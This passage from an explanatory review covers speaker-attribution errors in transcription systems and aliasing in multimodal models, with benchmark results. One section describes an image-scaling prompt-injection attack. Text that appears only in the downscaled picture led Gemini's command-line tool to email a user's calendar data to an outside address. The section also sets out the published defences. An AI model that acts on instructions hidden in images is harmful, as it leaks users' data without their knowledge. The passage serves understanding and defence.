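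Other results show how much the share varies. *Who Spoke When in Multi-Conversation* (2026) used artificially assembled conversations, *Indic DiarBench* (2026) used recordings in Indian languages, and *Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence* (2026) used audio from body-worn cameras. The last column of the table divides confusion by the amount of speech each program detected, because a program can only credit speech to the wrong person if it detected that speech.

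| System and recordings | Error rate | Speaker confusion | Detected speech given to the wrong person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, assembled conversations | 8.7% | 2.1% | 2% |
| Sarvam, Indian languages | 16.0% | 5.9% | 6% |
| Precision-2, office meetings | 25.4% | 9.6% | 11% |
| Body-worn cameras | 44.7% | 7.7% | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Indian languages | 74.0% | 26.5% | 45% |

The body-camera system has a much higher error rate than Precision-2 but slightly less confusion. Gemini 3 Pro, a general multimodal model, attributed nearly half of the speech it detected to the wrong person. Some of these errors may come from bad timing, because *Indic DiarBench* found the model's timestamps unreliable.

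A program's overall error rate can also fall while it credits more speech to the wrong speaker. *Anuvani-Diarization* (2026) adapted a model to Indian languages and lowered its error rate from 18.3% to 17.1%, the lowest of the systems it tested on 1,164 recordings. Missed speech fell by 2.2 percentage points, but speaker confusion rose by 0.4 points.

### Recognizing the same person next week

An assistant that answers questions such as "What did Ana agree to last week?" has to recognize Ana in every meeting. Ordinary scoring doesn't test this, because it matches labels to people separately for each recording. In September 2026, Vispute and colleagues tested it directly in a comparison that included ThyVoice, a system made by their employer, Foyer.

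The systems were tested on 129 office meetings totaling 13.3 hours. Twelve people took part, in groups of three to seven, and about 30% of the speech overlapped. Each meeting was run once as recorded and once with added noise. The tests also used recordings of two dinner parties with eight guests in total, cut into five-minute pieces to imitate a series of meetings. Every system received a single microphone channel.

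The tests compared ThyVoice with five commercial services and two open systems, SE-DiCoW and WhisperX. The other systems transcribed each meeting and labelled its speakers, and a voice-recognition service from PyannoteAI then compared each labelled speaker's voice with its stored voiceprints. If none matched well enough, the service stored a new one, provided there was enough usable audio. The tests therefore provide little evidence of how the other companies' own identity tools would perform.

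The researchers counted wrong, missing and added words under each speaker in two ways. cpWER pairs labels with people separately for each meeting, while SI-cpWER uses one pairing for all meetings. Suppose a system transcribes Ana perfectly but labels her speaker 1 in a meeting where she says 100 words and speaker 7 in another where she says 60. Her cpWER is 0%. SI-cpWER can pair her with only one label, so it uses speaker 1 and counts the other 60 words twice, as missing from Ana and as added by someone else. That makes 120 errors in 160 words, or 75%.

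The table shows both measures, with the figure for separate pairings first.

| System | Office meetings | Dinner parties | Identities created for the 12 people in the office |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThyVoice | 35.5% → 34.9% | 53.8% → 55.2% | 14 |
| ElevenLabs | 33.6% → 36.1% | 44.3% → 74.2% | 14–16 |
| PyannoteAI | 39.5% → 44.8% | 56.4% → 65.3% | 75 |
| AssemblyAI | 37.2% → 48.3% | 63.8% → 77.4% | 14 |
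| Deepgram | 55.1% → 58.7% | 88.9% → 90.0% | 26 |
| OpenAI | 47.2% → 61.1% | 71.5% → 80.5% | 71 |
| SE-DiCoW | 25.6% → 32.2% | 56.9% → 83.9% | 24 |
| WhisperX | 50.0% → 50.4% | 67.4% → 86.1% | 20 |

ElevenLabs had the lowest error at the dinner parties when identities were matched to people separately in each piece, but keeping one identity per person across pieces raised its error by 30 points. The number of identities is a poor guide to these errors. AssemblyAI created 14 identities for 12 people, yet its error rose by 11 points in the office meetings. It may have merged some people and split others.

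Vispute and colleagues conclude that ThyVoice beats every commercial service in all three conditions. Its lead over ElevenLabs in the office is doubtful because they compared a single ThyVoice run with the average of three ElevenLabs runs. The best ElevenLabs run scored 34.6% on the original recordings and 50.1% on the noisy ones, both slightly better than ThyVoice. SE-DiCoW also beat ThyVoice in both office conditions. ThyVoice's lead at the dinner parties is much larger but is based on two recordings. The researchers also only simulated following people from one day to the next, by processing separate sessions in a fixed order.

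A mistake in one meeting can also affect later ones. In a further experiment on 20 of the office meetings, ThyVoice always transcribed overlapping speech, but the researchers varied whether it could also use that speech to identify people. Allowing this raised the error under a single pairing from 41% to 68%, although the error within each meeting hardly changed. A likely reason is that a voiceprint made from two people talking at once resembles both of them, so it can match either one later.

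By default, ThyVoice tries to separate overlapping voices and discards any result that it can't match to a speaker. This gave the lowest error, 33%. Leaving out all overlapping speech gave 54%, because it removed so many words.

### Writing the words and the speaker together

Many services transcribe and diarize separately, then match the two by time. This can assign a word near a change of speaker to the wrong person. Chen, Ho and colleagues measured the effect in *From Who Said What to Who They Are* (2025), using ten recordings of home visits by clinicians. Speaker confusion was 7.9% for the diarization program alone and 9.6% after they combined its output with a transcript.

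A joint model avoids this step by producing the words and speaker labels together. *Balancing ASR and diarization in end-to-end LLMs for multi-talker speech recognition* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, June 2026) presents a joint model with 0.7 billion parameters. One network extracts features of the words and another extracts features of the voice. A small language model receives both sets of features in alternating blocks of 1.2 seconds, and after each turn it writes a marker followed by the speaker's number. Training penalizes wrong speaker numbers more heavily on long turns.

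Zheng and colleagues tested the model on two sets of Chinese meetings, AliMeeting and Aishell4. AliMeeting has much more overlapping speech. The table separates ordinary transcription errors, as a percentage of characters, from the extra errors that appear when the text must also be credited to the right speaker.

| System | AliMeeting, text | AliMeeting, added by speakers | Aishell4, text | Aishell4, added by speakers |
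|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better of two separate pipelines | 27.78% | 4.68 | 22.67% | 3.67 |
| VibeVoice-ASR, another joint model | 29.47% | 6.39 | 21.65% | 4.58 |
| Zheng and colleagues' model | 23.61% | 3.55 | 17.18% | 2.80 |

The new model made fewer speaker errors than the pipelines, but most of its advantage came from better transcription. Better attribution accounted for about a fifth of the improvement on AliMeeting and a seventh on Aishell4. VibeVoice-ASR, which has ten times as many parameters, attributed words less accurately than the pipelines, so joint training doesn't guarantee fewer speaker errors.

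Overlapping speech also caused the joint model to transcribe words that no one had said. It filled unclear passages with repeated short replies such as "yes", even after the researchers had removed such replies from the training transcripts. They reduced the problem by ignoring the hardest words during training.

The test recordings were at most 50 seconds long, so they don't show whether the model can label speakers consistently for an hour. *A Unified Speech LLM for Diarization and Speech Recognition in Multilingual Conversations* (Saengthong, Jiaramaneepinit and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in a joint model that processes up to 24 seconds at a time. Wrong labels in one segment carried over into later ones, and the team had to bring back a separate diarization program to keep the labels consistent across the recording.

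### Correcting labels from what people said

Chen and colleagues leave the transcription and diarization programs unchanged and pass their output to a general language model. Their program first compares each stretch of speech with the ten most similar-sounding stretches in the recording. If most of those have a different speaker label, it prompts the language model to identify the speaker from the surrounding conversation. When the language model's confidence is high, the program takes a majority vote among the original label, the label from the similar stretches and the language model's label.

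The language model also uses the whole transcript to identify each speaker. If it matches two labels to the patient, the program merges them. This helps when someone moves to another room and sounds different enough to get a second label.

On the home visits, the full method with GPT-4.1 cut speaker confusion from 9.6% to 2.8%. The next table shows where the improvement came from, starting from a version in which the researchers had already retranscribed some doubtful stretches.

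| Version | Speaker confusion |
|---|---|
| Before correction | 8.24% |
| Language model decides whenever the two voice-based labels disagree | 8.47% |
| Majority vote, if the language model is confident | 7.93% |
| Merging labels for the same person | 3.32% |
| Voting and merging, with duplicates removed | 2.84% |

Nearly all of the gain came from merging. Correcting individual turns helped only slightly, and it made the results worse when the language model alone settled the disagreements.

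The wording of a sentence can suggest the wrong speaker. Suppose a patient repeats a nurse's instructions to check them: "Two tablets in the morning, one at night." The sentence is originally labeled as the patient's, which is correct. But it is short, so most of the similar-sounding stretches happen to be the nurse's. The language model's output also favors the nurse, since nurses usually say such things. The vote therefore changes the label to the nurse, and the transcript no longer shows that the patient understood the dose.

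Content helps less when the speakers have similar roles. Chen and colleagues used language models to correct speaker labels from an open-source version of Pyannote for business meetings, where several people might be developers. Qwen3-8B, a small model, raised speaker confusion from 6.5% to 7.5%, while GPT-4.1 lowered it to 6.0%. The researchers attribute the smaller model's errors to merging different people with the same role. In *The Impact of Automatic Speech Transcription on Speaker Attribution*, Aggazzotti, Smith and colleagues (2025) describe a similar finding from earlier work, in which programs that identify people from their wording alone became less accurate, sometimes much less, when the speakers discussed the same topic.

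### A police report and a court transcript

Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026) describes a case in which the voice came from outside the conversation. An officer's body camera picked up the Disney film *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background, and the department's report-writing program then stated that the officer had turned into a frog. To avoid this error, the program needed to label each voice correctly and also detect that the film's characters were not at the scene.

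Language Log's *"Generative AI" != speech-to-text, diarization etc.* quotes a decision of July 23, 2026, in which the Court of Appeals of Indiana lists errors in a trial transcript. One error credited the trial court with a motion that the prosecution had presumably made. According to 404 Media's *A Court Reporter Submitted AI-Generated Errors in Official Court Transcript, Judge Says*, a footnote in the decision says that the errors looked like the work of generative AI. The cause is uncertain, because the footnote's conclusion is inferred from the errors themselves and a human typist could have made the same mistake. Checking the content might have caught this error, since judges normally rule on motions and don't make them.

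## Multimodal models that see shrunken images and skipped frames

Large multimodal models answer questions about pictures and videos. They often receive a reduced copy of what the user supplied, because every extra pixel or frame takes more computation. A program first shrinks large pictures and selects a small share of a video's frames. Both steps are forms of sampling, so both can create aliases. Shrinking a picture can turn fine stripes into broad ones, and skipping frames can make a wheel that spins forwards appear to turn backwards.

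### Keeping one pixel in sixteen

The simplest way to halve the length of a row of pixels is to keep every second one. If the pixels alternate between black and white, starting with black, this gives a solid black row, and nobody could tell from it whether the original was striped or plain black. Starting one pixel later gives a solid white row. Averaging each pair of pixels first gives grey, which is better because stripes this fine don't fit into half as many pixels.

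To shrink a picture to a quarter of its width and height, the same method keeps every fourth pixel in every fourth row. This leaves one pixel in sixteen, and the other fifteen have no effect on the result. A photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels goes from 12 million pixels to 750,000.

Some false patterns look plausible. Suppose the brightness of a striped shirt rises and falls smoothly every 5 pixels. If only every fourth pixel is kept, each sample falls a fifth of a cycle earlier than the last. The samples therefore take 20 pixels to repeat, and the small picture shows stripes four times too wide. Averaging each block of four pixels first reduces the false stripes to a quarter of their contrast. Averaging over a wider area can weaken them further, but it also blurs the picture slightly.

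### Text that the user never saw

An attacker can design a picture whose shrunken copy differs from what the user sees. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, published by the security firm Trail of Bits in August 2025, describes pictures that looked harmless at full size but contained readable text after shrinking. A picture of that text is an alias of the harmless-looking picture, because both shrink to nearly the same copy. The model reads the text correctly but mistakenly treats it as the user's instructions, although the user never saw it.

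The firm demonstrated the attack on Gemini's web interface, programming interface and command-line tool. It also worked on Google's Vertex AI Studio, on Google Assistant on an Android phone, and on Genspark, another AI product. In the command-line test, an uploaded picture caused Gemini to send the user's calendar data to an outside email address. Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size picture while the model received the small one. SecurityWeek's *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack* notes that victims are even less likely to discover an attack when they never see the resized picture.

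The idea is older than these products. *Decamouflage* (2020) credits Xiao and colleagues (2019) with introducing the attack and Quiring and colleagues (2020) with the first methods to prevent it. Trail of Bits also refers readers to Quiring and colleagues for a fuller explanation of why the attack is possible. The early targets were mainly computer vision systems that needed fixed-size pictures. *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020) points out that earlier security research had overlooked the resizing step. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) explains that the attack doesn't depend on the model, because the picture changes before the model receives it. The printed patterns that mislead stereo networks, by contrast, did not always transfer from one network to another.

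Trail of Bits recommends that services limit the size of uploads instead of shrinking them. If a service has to shrink a picture, it should show users the copy that the model will receive, even in command-line tools. The firm considers secure system design the strongest defence. In particular, text in a picture should never be able to start a sensitive action without the user's explicit confirmation. Requiring confirmation also protects against instructions that arrive in other ways, such as on a photographed sign. The firm advises against relying on whichever resizing method seems least vulnerable, because the attack isn't limited to common methods.

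Better resizing has practical drawbacks too. According to *Decamouflage*, the prevention methods of Quiring and colleagues were incompatible with existing resizing software or lowered picture quality. A service can instead try to detect manipulated pictures. *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* describes one method, in which a program shrinks a picture, enlarges it again and compares the result with the original. An ordinary photograph should only blur a little, but one with hidden content should look different afterwards.

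A market-news summary by AllMind AI reports that Google acknowledged the research but did not consider the issue a vulnerability in its default configuration. In Google's view, the risk arises only when a user has turned off safeguards. This fits Trail of Bits' account of the calendar demonstration, in which the default setup of Zapier, a service that connects apps, set the Gemini tool to skip confirmation. But Google's response addresses only what the assistant may do with the hidden text, not the difference between the picture on the screen and the one the model receives.

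### Shrinking inside the network

Vision networks also discard values internally. A convolutional network slides small filters over a picture and records how strongly each filter responds at every position. Between some layers, it shrinks this map of responses, often by keeping only the largest value in each small block.

Suppose a filter's responses along one row are 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, and so on. Keeping the larger value in each pair gives 0, 1, 0, 1. If the picture moves by one pixel, the responses become 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, and the same step gives 1, 1, 1, 1. The next layer receives a different pattern even though the object hasn't changed.

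*Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) applies the standard remedy from signal processing. The network takes the larger of two neighbouring values at every position, blurs the result, and then keeps every second value. The table shows the effect of a blur that gives half the weight to each value and a quarter to each of its neighbours.

| Method | Original position | Moved by one pixel |
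|---|---|---|
| Keep the larger of each pair | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Blur before keeping every second value | 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 |

The largest change falls from 1 to 0.25. Early convolutional networks had a crude form of this protection because they averaged neighbouring values, but most later designs dropped it. Zhang found that restoring a filter made a network's output steadier when the picture moved. Networks with such filters also became more accurate.

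*How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing* (2021) examines why networks work well without this protection. Their ordinary filters can, in principle, learn to blur, although the design doesn't force them to.

Other researchers have tried to improve on a single fixed blur. *Delving Deeper into Anti-aliasing in ConvNets* (2020) presents a network that chooses a different filter for each part of the picture. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) instead changes how the network selects the values it keeps, and adds a slight blur mainly to improve accuracy. According to *Alias-Free Convnets* (2023), none of the earlier filtering methods removed aliasing completely. One reason is that networks also apply non-linear functions, such as setting negative values to zero, which can create new fine detail that causes more aliasing.

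### Answers that change after a tiny shift

Multimodal models released years after Zhang's work are still sensitive to small shifts. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025) tested a broad set of them with harmless changes, such as moving the picture slightly, resizing it with padding or rephrasing the question. A substantial share of the answers changed under at least one of these. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, two of the leading models tested, often failed after shifts of only a few pixels.

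These failures don't show how much of the problem is aliasing. Rephrasing the question also changed answers, even though the pixels stayed the same. And many multimodal models cut a picture into square patches, so a small shift can move part of a letter from one patch to the next.

*Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (September 2026) found that slight changes in exposure could reverse the answers of even frontier models. Brightening a picture doesn't move anything relative to the sampling grid, so spatial aliasing is an unlikely explanation. In one example, a model wrote identical text about both versions until it chose "a new task" for one and "another task" for the other, and it later predicted different actions. This suggests that the two continuations had nearly equal scores, so a tiny change in the input was enough to change which one the model chose.

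Unstable answers can still help predict errors. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* reports that the stability of small open models' answers predicted with high precision whether much larger closed models would answer correctly. A program could give a small model several shifted copies of a picture and flag the question if its answers differ.

### A wheel that appears to turn backwards

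Suppose a wheel with one white mark turns clockwise 0.9 times a second and a camera takes one frame a second. Between frames, the mark moves 324° clockwise, so it ends up where a 36° anticlockwise move would have put it. The wheel therefore appears to turn anticlockwise once every ten seconds. At two frames a second, the mark moves 162° between frames and the wheel appears to turn clockwise. To meet the sampling condition, the camera must take more than 1.8 frames a second.

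A second frame rate can resolve the ambiguity, as a second frequency does for a depth camera, but the program needs the exact time of each frame.

Skipped frames can also lose an event altogether. If a warning light flashes once for a tenth of a second, a camera that takes one frame a second has a 10% chance of catching it. When the camera misses the flash, the model has no signal to misinterpret and can only guess from the rest of the scene.

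Models skip frames to save computation. *EchoPrune* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual settings for LLaVA-OV, an open video model. It takes 32 frames and turns each one into 196 tokens, for a total of 6,272. At the same rate, using all 1,800 frames of a one-minute video recorded at 30 frames a second would take 352,800 tokens.

### Events that last half a second

*Moment-Video* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models perceive brief events. The team collected 1,000 videos and wrote a question about a short moment in each, such as how many times something happens or which way an object moves after an impact. In 300 of the videos, they marked the 609 events a viewer needs to see to answer the question. The median event lasted 0.54 seconds, and 88% lasted a second or less.

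People answered 84% of a sample of the questions correctly. The best of the 34 models, Seed-2.0-Pro, got 39.6% right on the full set. A multiple-choice answer counts only if the model picks the right option in every tested order of the options. The next table shows how overall accuracy changed with the frame rate.

| Model | 1 frame a second | 5 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.9% | 38.3% | 36.3% | 36.6% |
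| Gemini 3 Flash | 26.9% | 36.2% | 37.0% | 34.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 24.1% | 24.8% | 25.3% | 25.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 22.8% | 26.4% | 25.6% | 27.1% |

Raising the rate from one frame a second to five helped both Gemini models considerably, but higher rates added little or nothing. Gemini 3.1 Pro's drop from 38.3% to 36.3% is 20 questions in 1,000 and may be due to chance. For models that receive a series of separate pictures, part of the levelling off comes from the test itself, because Liu and colleagues sent them at most 128 frames per video. Any video longer than 16 seconds, about a quarter of the set, therefore supplied the same number of frames at 8 and 16 frames a second.

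To find out whether the models still lacked evidence, two people reviewed the frames that each model had received for the 300 marked videos. The frames clearly showed only 42–44% of the necessary events at one frame a second, but 90–97% at eight. For each of the four open-weight models in this part of the review, the reviewers judged that 278 to 291 of the 300 samples contained enough evidence to answer the question at the higher rate. The models' accuracy on those samples was only 21–32%.

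The reviewers knew the correct answers, which may have made the evidence look clearer than it was. But another test supports the same conclusion. For 43 questions, three open models received every frame of the video, so sampling could not have removed anything. They answered 9, 5 and 13 correctly.

When Liu and colleagues removed the frames that showed the necessary events, Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy on the marked videos fell from 30.7% to 15.7%, so the model had used some of this evidence. Shuffling the frames lowered its accuracy on the full set from 27.3% to 19.4%. The loss was largest on counting questions, and the model's score for noticing whether something had happened hardly changed; a single frame can show that an object has fallen, but not how many times.

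In an earlier test, Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues (*Time Blindness*, 2025) made 451 videos in which every frame, viewed alone, looks like random noise. The noise inside a hidden shape or word moves differently from the noise around it, so viewers see the shape only while the video plays. People identified 98% correctly, while every model, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored zero. Skipping frames makes such small movements harder to follow, so the zero scores could come from frame sampling, a failure to use motion, or both.

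### Counting bounces and blinks

In real videos, the speed of events is hard to separate from their number and from clutter in the scene. Baskar, Cai and colleagues (2026) therefore generated 2,190 simple 24-second videos for *The Low-Frequency Trap*. In each video, a ball bounces off walls, an object blinks, or a display changes state and holds it until the next change. Each video has 0 to 12 events, spaced at 0.5 to 4 per second. The model has to count the events and list the time of each one.

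The study, published in August 2026, mainly tested Gemini 3.6 Flash, which received about one frame a second. The model counted correctly in 37.1% of the state-change videos, 19.6% of the bouncing-ball videos and 6.4% of the blinking videos. This order makes sense because a new state is still visible in the next frame, while a blink may fall entirely between frames. When state changes came no more than once a second, the model reliably counted up to 12. It could not reliably count blinks, even when there was only one.

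Regular motion can also produce a true alias. If a ball bounces between two walls at a steady speed and completes a round trip every second, frames taken one second apart will always show it in the same place, just as they would show a ball that isn't moving.

Baskar and colleagues tested whether better sampling would help by giving the model four frames a second of the bouncing ball. In another version, they gave it only three frames around each true bounce. The table shows the share of correct counts and a score for the listed times. That score combines the share of listed events that were real with the share of real events that the model listed.

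| Frames supplied | Correct counts | Event times |
|---|---|---|
| About one a second | 19.6% | 36.6% |
| Four a second | 29.3% | 3.7% |
| Three around each bounce | 68.6% | 9.7% |

More frames improved the counts but made the listed times much worse. At four frames a second, 28% of the videos with at least one bounce had a correct count but a list of times that mostly didn't match the real events. Baskar and colleagues conclude that extra frames can raise a score without making the model follow events faithfully. The model may also have had trouble converting a frame's position in the sequence into a time, which would lower the timing score even if it had seen the bounce.

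When the frames were chosen around the bounces, the model didn't have to search for them, and it was nearly perfect up to five bounces. Its accuracy fell to 57% at eight bounces and nearly to zero at ten or more. There were three frames for each bounce, so the model could have worked out the answer from the number of frames, but it evidently didn't. It had difficulty keeping count even when the frames showed every bounce.

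The same choice of frames lowered accuracy at counting state changes from about 37% to 6%. A bounce is recognizable from a few frames, but counting state changes also requires seeing the periods between them, which show that a state has persisted.

Simple animations leave out much of what makes real videos difficult. Baskar and colleagues also tested 151 real clips of repeated exercises. Most correct answers came from clips with fewer than four repetitions. They checked only the final counts for the real clips, so the results don't show where the counting went wrong.

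### Newer models and larger frame budgets

Baskar and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which receives a video as a series of pictures. The service they used accepted at most 50 pictures per request. A 24-second video yields 48 pictures at two frames a second and 96 at four, so they could not test the faster rate. The model counted blinks correctly in 7.1% of the videos at one frame a second and 14.4% at two. With frames chosen around each blink, it reached 76.4%, so most of the difficulty in this task was getting the evidence to the model. On state changes, it scored 55–59% at two frames a second but 8.5% with frames chosen around each change.

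DeepSeek-v4.1-Flash, one of the newer open models in Liu and colleagues' tests, scored 22.6% at one frame per second and 29.0% at eight. Neither study includes Gemini 4 Carbon, which the software developer Simon Willison reports is now generally available.

Liu and colleagues tested two programs that choose frames relevant to the question, and neither consistently improved accuracy over evenly spaced frames. One of them covered 567 of the 609 marked events, compared with 582 for even spacing, because it took more frames from some parts of a video and fewer from others.

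EchoPrune keeps more frames but discards parts of each one. It compares each patch of a frame with nearby patches in the previous frame. A patch that the earlier ones predict well, such as part of a motionless wall, probably adds nothing new. EchoPrune keeps the patches that are hardest to predict and most relevant to the question, which lets some models process up to 20 times as many frames with the same number of tokens.

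With 256 frames instead of 32, EchoPrune raised LLaVA-OV's average score on a group of video tests from 52.1 to 54.7. These tests cover general understanding of videos up to two hours long, so they don't measure how well EchoPrune preserves half-second events. A small, fast event might change only a few patches, and the extra frames help only if EchoPrune keeps those patches.
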